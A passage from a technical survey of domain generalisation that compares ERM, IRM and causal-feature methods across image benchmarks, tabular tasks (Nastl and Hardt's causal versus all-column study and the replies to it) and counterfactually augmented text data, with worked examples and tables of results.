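| How common the symptom is (as in DANN) | 45% | 17% | No |
| How common it is among people with the disease (as in C-DANN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| How likely a patient with the symptom is to have the disease (as in IRM) | 89% | 47% | No |

The right requirement depends on the causal structure, and a modeller who picks the wrong one may discard useful information. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method meant to avoid this choice. It measures how badly the learned features violate each of the three requirements and gives more weight to the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. They prove that the method identifies the right structure if the data follow one of three causal diagrams and the environments vary enough. They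 report the best accuracy to date on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home.

Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, also claim gains on real data, in both average and worst-environment accuracy. They distinguish causal diagrams for which ERM already learns transferable features from those for which it doesn't, so on their account no method should be expected to do best in every case. Jiang and Teney (2025), in *OOD-Chameleon*, go further and train a model to predict which algorithm will suit a given dataset.

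### Accuracy on the line

Among models tested on the same pair of datasets, those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes an example in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

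The line becomes straight after a probit transform, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. The transform converts 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to 2. On this scale, each model's in-distribution value is roughly a times its out-of-distribution value, where a is the same for every model. If a is 2, for example, models with in-distribution accuracies of 84% and 98% will have out-of-distribution accuracies of about 69% and 84%.

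Many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. A model that relied on one would gain accuracy in distribution and lose it elsewhere, which would make the line slope downwards. If that seldom happens, the simplest way to improve accuracy in a new environment is to improve it in the training environment, which is what ERM is designed to do.

### The objection that the benchmarks don't test for shortcuts

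Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the line slopes upwards because the benchmarks don't include shifts that make shortcuts harmful, so they can't show whether a method has removed a shortcut.

The X₁ → Y → X₂ example illustrates this with four models, each of which divides its weight differently between X₁ and X₂. The table gives their mean squared errors for three values of v, the noise variance in X₂.

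| Weight on X₂ | Training (v = 0.25) | Mild shift (v = 0.5) | Severe shift (v = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 6.44 |

Under the mild shift, the models rank as they did in training, and the one that relies most on X₂ still performs best. The severe shift reverses the ranking. On a benchmark made from the mild shift, ERM would therefore score higher than a method that had successfully removed X₂.

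*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a benchmark is useful only if the non-causal correlations either reverse in the new environment or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. When they reverse, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy do not have a strong positive correlation. Such a correlation, known as accuracy on the line, is therefore a warning sign that the benchmark may be unsuitable.

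Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model could score well by detecting the tube, then miss patients who had not yet been treated. Exposing this problem would require testing the model on X-rays of untreated patients, who have no tube. Testing it at a second hospital would not be enough if that hospital's X-rays also came mostly from treated patients.

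Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. Only a few meet their criterion for testing robustness to shortcuts. They suggest building new datasets around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change many correlations at once.

*NICO++* (2023) presents its benchmark's high covariate shift and low concept shift as merits. The pictures vary a great deal between environments, while the relation between picture and label stays nearly the same. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can recognise a dog in an unfamiliar setting, but a poor way to test whether it has stopped using a shortcut, because a shortcut that reverses is itself a form of concept shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noticed that Colored MNIST was the only DomainBed dataset in which the environment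 seemed to affect how the label depends on the image.

The objection weakens the case against IRM but is not evidence that IRM works. ERM's good results on these benchmarks suggest that shortcuts stay useful under many naturally occurring shifts, but they do not show that causal training fails when a shortcut reverses. Someone who expects shortcuts to stay useful has little reason to accept the loss of accuracy that invariance brings. In Haavelmo's terms, the shortcuts have little autonomy but have persisted in the data that researchers happened to collect. It is unclear how far this holds for hospitals or courts, since nobody chose the benchmark datasets to represent the places where people use models.

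### Reversals hidden in the average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts in the existing benchmarks. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each one classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset was about −0.3 or lower.

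| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| WILDS CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| WILDS Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| WILDS Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

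For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the examples and −0.60 in the subset. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. In Terra Incognita, the subset contained partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the other examples looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

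A search through thousands of examples for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers tested each subset on models that they had not used to select it. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified examples had a weak one, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The results are good evidence that higher average accuracy can conceal worse performance for some groups of patients. They are weaker evidence about new environments, because OODSelect chooses examples by how the models performed on them, and a hospital's patients are not selected that way. The preprint says that accuracy on the line is "often" an artefact of averaging over different kinds of example, whereas the published abstract says only that it "can be".

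If only 6% of the PACS test pictures show a reversal, Behnam and Wang's record accuracy on that benchmark is weak evidence that their method removed a shortcut, because many other kinds of improvement could have produced it.

### Pretraining on large and varied data

Since DomainBed appeared, the largest gains on its datasets have come with better pretrained networks. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from the web and kept its accuracy under shifts that badly affected earlier models. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons for this robustness, including the size of the training set, the use of captions and the training objective. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main reason and the others contributed little or nothing.

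To show how much has changed since 2020, the table compares DomainBed's ERM results from that year with the top entries on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, *Domain Generalization On Office Home* and *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* leaderboards.

| Dataset | ERM in DomainBed | Top leaderboard entry | Pretrained network in the top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 65.5% | CLIP |
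| Office-Home | 67.5% | 90.6% | OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 69.6% | ConvNeXt-B |

Gains of 22 to 24 points are much larger than the differences between training methods in DomainBed. Pretraining can't account for all of the improvement, because the top entries also use newer training methods, including CORAL for Terra Incognita. Neither IRM nor REx is among the top six entries on any of the three leaderboards, but these include only the results people chose to submit.

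To test whether a causal objective helps, researchers would need to keep the pretrained network fixed and change only the objective. Four of the Terra Incognita entries come close, since they all use the RegNetY-16GF network. Ensemble of Averages, which combines several ordinarily trained models, scores 61.1%, and GMDG, which has a more elaborate training objective, scores 60.7%. Adding SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over the course of training, raises GMDG to 65%, and MIRO, which also uses SWAD, scores 64.3%. On this dataset, averaging helped more than the choice of objective, though none of the four entries uses IRM's penalty.

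Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a new environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that even supervised pretraining on ImageNet may leak information about the test environment. The concern is greater for CLIP, which was trained on web images that probably included many sketches and cartoons. A high score on the sketches in PACS may then show that the model saw many sketches in pretraining, which is useful in practice but isn't generalisation to a new environment.

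Diverse data and causal training are only partly alternatives, because both depend on examples in which the shortcut fails. Even a very large dataset does not help if it lacks such examples. If nearly all the available X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, collecting more of them will not teach a model to recognise the condition when there is no tube.

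## Causal features against all features in real data

DomainBed compared training methods, so its results don't show whether the causal idea failed or only the methods did. Tables with named columns allow a more direct test, because researchers can pick out the columns that influence the label, train ordinary models on those alone, and compare them with the same models trained on every column. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks. Models trained on all the columns had the highest accuracy in every task, within the margin of error, both in and out of distribution.

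### Sorting the columns

The tasks include predicting whether a person has diabetes, earns at least $56,000, voted in a presidential election or will die in hospital. Fourteen come from TableShift and two from other American surveys. The environments are regions, schools, types of insurance and the like. Nastl and Hardt read the research on each subject, consulted a medical practitioner, and sorted the columns into four groups:

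- Causal columns almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them.
- Arguably causal columns include all of the causal ones. They also include columns that influence the label but may be influenced by it in turn, and columns that plausibly influence it.
- Anti-causal columns are almost certainly effects of the label, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.
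- The remaining columns have no plausible direct causal link to the label.

In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. The four causal features are sex, education, marital status and having smoked in the past. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people change what they eat after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes count as effects. So does health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people to get it.

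| Task | Environments | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | US region | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | US region | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Correct answers by students | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | none |
| Hospital mortality | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

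The strict causal group leaves out many strong causes. For income, it consists of age, sex, race and place of birth. Occupation and hours worked are only arguably causal, because a person with other sources of income may choose different work. For deaths in intensive care, it consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, with no measure of how ill the patient is. These groups clearly don't meet the worst-case theorem's assumption that the data include all the causes.

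### All the columns do best

For each group of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 types of model, or 23 if the task had at least two usable training environments, and tried 50 settings for each type. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results and 510,860 including all the further checks. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, then compared the Pareto fronts of in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy for each group of columns.

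Models using all the columns did best on both measures in all 16 tasks, and those using the arguably causal columns did better than those using only the causal ones in all 16, again up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models with only causal columns did little more than predict the majority class. The results across the three groups of columns fit the accuracy-on-the-line pattern.

The size of the lead varies a lot between tasks. For diabetes, the plotted accuracies range only from about 87.2% to 87.8% in distribution and from 82.5% to 83.5% out of distribution, including those of a model that gives everyone the same answer. For income, the plotted out-of-distribution accuracies span about 20 points.

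In seven tasks, models using all the columns lost significantly less accuracy under shift than the causal models, although one might expect causal models to have the smaller shift gap. The causal models had a smaller gap only for hospital mortality, and only because they predicted the majority class. Models using the arguably causal columns and models using all the columns had indistinguishable gaps in 15 of the 16 tasks.

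Five tasks had anti-causal columns. Used alone, these columns did no better in distribution than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal columns improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five. A symptom that predicts little by itself can still help to distinguish between people who have the same risk factors.

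*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) used Nastl and Hardt's groups of columns to train five methods on tasks from the same benchmark. Its averages give a better idea of where the gains come from. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
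| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Moving from the causal to the arguably causal columns adds between 1.8 and 6.9 points of accuracy. Adding the remaining columns changes accuracy by less than two points, and three of the five methods get slightly worse. These figures are averages over five random settings per method, so the low ones for IRM and REx may partly reflect poor settings. Still, the results suggest that most of the gain comes from including probable causes that the strict group omits. Nastl and Hardt's study is strong evidence against using only the few columns that are certain to be causes, but weaker evidence that columns with no causal role help much.

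### Checks, causal methods and causal discovery

Some columns are bound to have been sorted into the wrong group, so Nastl and Hardt tested how much such errors mattered. They removed the causal columns one at a time and added single columns to the arguably causal group. In 14 tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets of the columns. No selection significantly beat the full set except in one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly at the first attempt. In that task, accuracy at new schools rose when they removed the column that records which skill the question tests.

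This exception doesn't support the case for causal features, because the skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. Nastl and Hardt call the result an oddity and note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A possible reason is that the training data had too few examples of the skills taught at the new schools. The worst-case theorem doesn't cover this problem, because it assumes the modeller already knows how the causes determine the label.

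On the eight tasks with enough training environments for causal training methods, IRM, REx and three related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns. In accuracy, they usually fell between these models and ordinary models trained on the causal columns. The causal methods may have learned something similar to the hand-picked groups, or they may just have been less accurate.

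Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for subsets of columns with a stable relation to the label, was usable on six tasks. On four, no subset passed the test. On the voting task, it found no causes. On the unemployment task, it returned two columns, a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether they had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt consider the relationship column neither a cause nor an effect of unemployment, and the work column an effect. ICP's guarantee against false causes depends on its assumptions, which probably failed here.

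The four rejections are direct evidence that the relation between columns and label was not perfectly stable in those tasks, whichever columns are used. They don't show that the instability was large, because the income test had 121,154 records, enough to detect differences far too small to affect a prediction.

### When does the best classifier stay the best?

Nastl and Hardt suggest an explanation for their results. They say that if every environment is a positive reweighting of every other, the classifier with the fewest errors in one environment also has the fewest in the rest. In a positive reweighting, some kinds of example become more common and others rarer, but none disappears. With good models and plenty of data, the best policy would then be to approximate the classifier that makes the fewest errors using all the features.

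As stated, this is true only for some reweightings. Suppose the new environment multiplies the frequency of examples with features x and label y by w(x, y). For people with features x, the odds of label 1 against label 0 are then multiplied by

w(x, 1) / w(x, 0).

If the weights depend only on the features, this ratio is 1 and the relation between features and label does not change. This is covariate shift, and the claim holds. If the weights depend on the label, the relation can change. In the example of the two clinics, half the patients at the first have the disease and one in ten at the second. Moving from the first to the second gives each patient with the disease a weight of 0.2 and each healthy patient a weight of 1.8, so the ratio is 1/9. The odds of disease for a patient with the symptom fall from 8:1 to 8:9, so the best guess switches from "ill" to "healthy" even though every weight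 is positive.

Label-dependent weights are harmless if they never move a label's probability across 50%. A patient whose records indicate a 99% chance of disease in the first clinic would still have a 92% chance in the second. The explanation is therefore more plausible when the columns nearly determine the label than it is for hypertension or hospital readmission, where even the best models were right less than 70% of the time.

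### Are the "causal" columns stable?

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 that the study had not tested the causal idea under the conditions it requires. They looked at the three tasks where causal models were furthest behind, using Nastl and Hardt's own plots of concept shift, which is how much a column's relation to the label changes between environments. Several "causal" columns had large shifts, including race and place of birth for income, and age and difficulty seeing or thinking for public health insurance. Many of the non-causal columns had little or no shift. On this view, a model with access to stable non-causal columns would be expected to do better.

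Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the sorting was wrong or there were hidden confounders. But these plots show one column at a time, and the theory guarantees stability only given all the causes together. Suppose that, in every region, 70% of older people with a degree have a high income, against 30% of those without one. If 20% of older people have a degree in one region and 60% in another, then 38% of older people have a high income in the first region and 54% in the second. Age would show a concept shift even though age and education affect income in the same way in both regions.

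So a large shift in a single column does not show that the column was wrongly labelled as a cause or that a confounder is missing from the data. A column that looks stable alone may also be unstable in combination with others. The plots are still relevant to Nastl and Hardt's causal models, because the strict group for income included age but left out education. A model using only age would predict a low income for an older person in the first region, and the same prediction would be wrong more often than not in the second.

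The same example supports the corrected reweighting explanation. The two regions differ only in how common each combination of age and education is, so the best classifier that uses both columns is the same in each. Dropping education turns a harmless covariate shift into a concept shift, which is a reason to prefer more columns even if the extra ones aren't causes.

Another, simpler possibility is that the causal effects themselves vary between places. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California, and that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to hold everywhere. Race and place of birth may affect income partly through discrimination, which may vary in severity by region.

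To show when causal features win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated a label as

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data, the model with all the features did better. With s = −1, the causal model did. The relation doesn't in fact have to reverse. If r is unrelated to x, the full model misses by (s − 1)·(b·r) plus noise and the causal model by s·(b·r) plus noise, so the causal model wins as soon as s falls below one half. The formula does treat r as part of what produces y, so read as a structural equation it would make r a cause whose effect changes. It works better as a description of a correlation.

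Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations. They generated data from a known causal graph with causes, effects, shortcuts and confounders, then shifted one part of the system at a time by up to ten units. The full set of features performed best except when only the anti-causal features shifted, and shifted strongly.

The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Machlanski and colleagues also think the assumptions failed, but they object that nobody first checked whether the columns were stable. In practice, a modeller could usually check this only across the training environments. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, and suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia as one place to look for a success.

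### Hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues trace the problem to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. The hospital records that omit how ill each patient was can illustrate this. Let X be the dose of a drug, U the unrecorded severity of the illness and Y the patient's recovery. Sicker patients get higher doses, and the drug helps everyone equally:

- X := U + n
- Y := X − 2U + e

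Both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, U is the same for all patients in a hospital. The two training hospitals are the same size, with U equal to 0 in the first and 4 in the second. In a new hospital, U is 10. The table gives the mean squared error of three predictors.

| Predictor of recovery | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 − 0.6·X (regression on the dose) | 4.2 | 13.8 |
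| X − 4 (the true effect of the dose) | 17 | 257 |
| X − 2 × the hospital's average dose | 1 | 1 |

Regression on the pooled data makes the drug look harmful, because a high dose is a sign of serious illness. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The regression still predicts much better than a model with the correct causal effect and a fixed starting point, because the dose carries information about the severity of the illness.

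The third predictor works because the hospital's average dose stands in for the missing severity. A new hospital can calculate that average before it has recorded any recoveries. The correction works only if severity is the sole reason doses differ between hospitals. If doctors at the new hospital gave everyone five units more out of habit, the error would rise from 1 to 101.

Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation with the same structure. A linear regression on X alone learned the wrong direction, and IRM, REx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, corrected the direction. Adding a feature that carried information about U improved the predictions further. A regression given U itself served as the upper limit on performance.

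### Splitting up the predictive information

To explain this in general, Reddy and colleagues break down the information that a prediction Ŷ gives about the label. Mutual information, written I(A; B), is how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. With Φ for the features that the model extracts and E for the environment, they prove that

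I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½·[ I(Y; E) + I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) − I(Y; E | Φ) ].

The terms have these meanings:

- I(Φ; Y | E) is what the features reveal about the label within an environment.
- I(Φ; Y | Ŷ) is what they reveal about it that the prediction fails to use.
- I(Y; E) and I(Φ; E) measure how far the labels and the features differ between environments.
- I(Φ; E | Y) measures how far the features differ for a given label. IRM, on their account, tries to reduce this.
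- I(Y; E | Φ) is the concept shift that remains once the features are known.

They then claim that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder influences both the inputs and the label, and the inputs are either all causes or all effects of the label. Only the first two terms would remain, so looking for features that behave the same in every environment would not be enough. A model should also learn the relation within each one as fully as possible.

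The breakdown is correct, but the bracket is not zero in general. Suppose a hidden variable makes X and Y each equal to 1 in 90% of cases in one environment and 10% in another of the same size, and X has only a tiny effect on Y. Within either environment, knowing X barely helps predict Y. In the pooled data, guessing that Y equals X is right 82% of the time, so X provides about 0.32 bits of information about Y, all of it from the bracket. The proof compares the sizes of the terms by checking which causal paths are open, but open paths indicate only whether two variables can be related, not how strongly.

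The advice to learn environment-specific relations can still be good, as the hospital example shows, but it doesn't follow from the theorem as stated. It is also hard to follow in practice, because a new environment comes without labels from which to learn its relation. Reddy and colleagues cite a method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate expert model for each value of the hidden confounder. The method requires the new environment to contain only confounder values seen in training.

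### Looking for confounding in the benchmark tasks

As evidence that hidden confounding is common, Reddy and colleagues estimated the four kinds of shift in eight of the tasks and found all four in each, as one would expect if a hidden confounder had shifted. But their figures for concept shift can't be right. Each label has two values, so knowing the environment can provide at most one bit of information about it, yet seven of the eight estimates are close to 2. Concept shift should also equal I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E), and the last column of the table gives the values calculated this way.

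| Task | Label shift, I(Y; E) | Covariate shift, I(X; E) | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.019 | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Food stamps | 0.030 | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Diabetes | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Readmission | 0.068 | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Income | 0.075 | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Hypertension | 0.183 | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
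| Students' answers | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Public health insurance | 0.412 | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.421 |

The recalculated values are rough because they combine three estimates, but they are at least possible. They suggest that concept shift exists in every task and is small in about half of them. In that half, the reweighting explanation may be nearly correct.

Concept shift can occur without a hidden confounder. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and these rules directly change how a household's circumstances determine whether it receives them. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible confounders for several tasks. It suggested plausible ones, such as a state's economic policies, but its suggestions are weak evidence.

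They found that the first two terms of the breakdown together rose with accuracy across the five methods. We would expect the same of almost any measure of how well predictions match labels, so this does little to confirm the theory. XGBoost scored highest on both. In Reddy and colleagues' slides for the revised paper, an ordinary neural network has an out-of-distribution accuracy of 80.9%, against 65.5% for IRM.

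Their explanation of why extra columns help is more convincing. A column that neither causes the label nor results from it can still carry information about a hidden confounder. Nastl and Hardt's checks fit this explanation. When predicting income, accuracy in the new region fell significantly after they removed marital status or insurance through an employer, which they think reflect a person's economic and social circumstances. When predicting sepsis, accuracy fell after they removed the column that identifies the hospital, perhaps because hospitals serve people with different risks.

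A proxy for a confounder helps only while it remains linked to that confounder. In Jalaldoust and colleagues' example, the feature W lost that link in the target environment. The first version of *When Shift Happens* (2026) recommended "proxies for hidden confounders". The version published at a conference in January 2026 refers more broadly to non-causal but informative columns.

### Causal structure as a soft guide

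If discarding non-causal columns reduces accuracy, causal knowledge might be more useful for prioritising columns than for excluding them. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to automated feature engineering, in which a program builds new columns from existing ones, for example by taking a logarithm or dividing one column by another.

CAFE estimates a causal graph from the training data and sorts the columns into direct causes of the label, indirect causes and the rest. Three learning agents then build new columns step by step. One picks a group of columns, one picks an operation, and one picks a second group if the operation needs two inputs. They earn a reward when the new column improves accuracy on validation data, and the reward is larger if the column draws on likely causes. The agents can still use the columns not classed as causes at every step.

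CAFE had the best score on 14 of 15 public datasets, usually by a small margin. When Malarkkan and colleagues grouped the columns by correlation instead of by the causal graph, the score fell by 8% on one wine-quality dataset and by 3% on Boston house prices. The causal grouping itself therefore seems to improve the score, at least when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

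They tested natural distribution shifts with Folktables, a collection of American census data that also supplied several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. They trained on data from California and tested on Texas and Ohio, and separately trained on data from 2014 and tested on 2018. CAFE kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its in-distribution performance. In two of the three cases, GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance, did worse than a model with no feature engineering.

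This shows that careless feature engineering can reduce robustness, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the causal graph, because CAFE and GRFG differ in other ways and the comparison with correlation-based grouping did not involve a shift. The share of performance retained is also an imperfect measure, for the same reason as the shift gap. CAFE's estimate of the graph assumes linear relations and no hidden confounders. If Reddy and colleagues are right about census data, the second assumption is false there, and some of the columns that CAFE favours as causes will be proxies for unrecorded variables.

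## Counterfactual training examples, from text classifiers to reward models

The studies of tabular data changed which columns a model could use. Text, such as a film review, has no columns to remove, so researchers often change the training examples and leave the training objective alone. They edit an example to change one factor, give the new version the correct label, and train on both versions.

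### One review, two kinds of edit

The sentiment edit in the table is adapted from one that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. The change of actor comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021).

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Adam Sandler is in one of the worst scenes in any sports film. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |
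| Sentiment edited | Adam Sandler is in one of the wildest scenes in any sports film. 8 stars out of 10. | Positive |
| Actor edited | Hugh Grant is in one of the worst scenes in any sports film. 3 stars out of 10. | Negative |

Suppose 100 training reviews mention Sandler, 80 of them negative, and 100 mention Grant, 80 of them positive. A classifier could get 80% of the labels right from the name alone. If we add a copy of every review, rewritten to express the opposite sentiment, each actor has 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and the name no longer predicts the label. Adding copies that swap the actor's name but keep the sentiment produces the same totals.

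Swapping the actors requires someone to suspect first that names are a shortcut. Editing the sentiment also removes shortcuts that nobody has thought of, such as the words "sports film", because the editor leaves them in place while the label changes, so they appear with both labels. However, this treats everything the editor leaves in place as irrelevant, including words that do convey sentiment.

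### Reviews edited by people

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 per review to reverse the sentiment of IMDB film reviews without making unnecessary changes. They trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews and the same number of revised ones. The table gives accuracy for two of them, BERT and a simple linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM).

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
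|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, replacing half with revisions lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9.0 points on revised ones. With 19,000 originals, adding the revisions did not lower the accuracy of either BERT or the SVM. The SVM had learned to treat "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one, but both associations disappeared when it was trained on the combined data.

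The revised reviews are an easy test for a model trained on revisions by the same pool of workers. Reviews from Amazon and Yelp and posts from Twitter are a better test. On these, training on the mixed set beat training on an equal number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, and BERT gained between 3.6 and 5.1 points. This is good evidence that the edits helped, but without a control group of reviews with other kinds of edit, it doesn't show that they helped because they were causal. Using equal numbers of reviews also favours the mixed set, because film sites provide reviews with star ratings for free, while each revision took a worker about five minutes.

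The results for natural language inference were less favourable. BERT scored 73.5% on ordinary SNLI sentence pairs after training on a mixture of original and revised pairs, compared with 77.8% after training on a set of the same size containing only original pairs.

### Edits that cover too little

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how the edits can do harm. Given a premise about two children eating pizza and the hypothesis "The two children are eating something", an editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number words appear equally often with each label, so the model learns to ignore them as if they were a shortcut.

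Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with stable features, whose relation to the label does not change, and shortcut features. Suppose there are four equally strong stable features, and the shortcuts are as predictive in training as all four together. The table gives the error, calculated from their equations, in an environment where the shortcuts are uninformative. Error is the average squared difference from the predictions of an ideal model, which uses all four stable features and no shortcuts.

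| Training data | Error |
|---|---|
| No edited examples | 0.17 |
| Edits change one stable feature | 0.30 |
| Edits change two | 0.17 |
| Edits change three | 0.07 |
| Edits change all four | 0 |

Editing a single feature completely removes the model's reliance on shortcuts, but it nearly doubles the error because the model also stops using the other three stable features. To avoid increasing the error, the edits must cover at least half of the stable features' combined strength. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 77%, which does not follow from their stated equations, but the conclusion is the same.

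They found the same pattern in real edits. They sorted crowd workers' revisions of SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, on 700 originals and 700 revisions of one type. They trained the baseline on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on different types of revision.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
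|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raised performance on other insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it on negations by 14. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, transferred best, though it still did worse than training on ordinary data for numbers and negation.

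Joshi and He then kept the total at 1,400 examples and added one type of edit at a time, starting with insertions. Accuracy on MNLI, the new environment, rose as they added types. The amount of data didn't change, so the gain must have come from the kinds of edits used. This suggests that variety helps, but they added the types in only one order, so the gain may partly reflect which types came later.

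Collecting more edits of the same few types didn't have this effect. Above about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI pairs gave better accuracy on MNLI than the same number of edited ones. On a dataset of yes/no questions, adding more edits lowered the score in a new environment. Better pretraining also removed the benefit. With edited data, BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%.

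Edits can even strengthen a shortcut. In SNLI, words such as "not" were more strongly associated with contradiction in the workers' revisions than in the original pairs. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a negation but did not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

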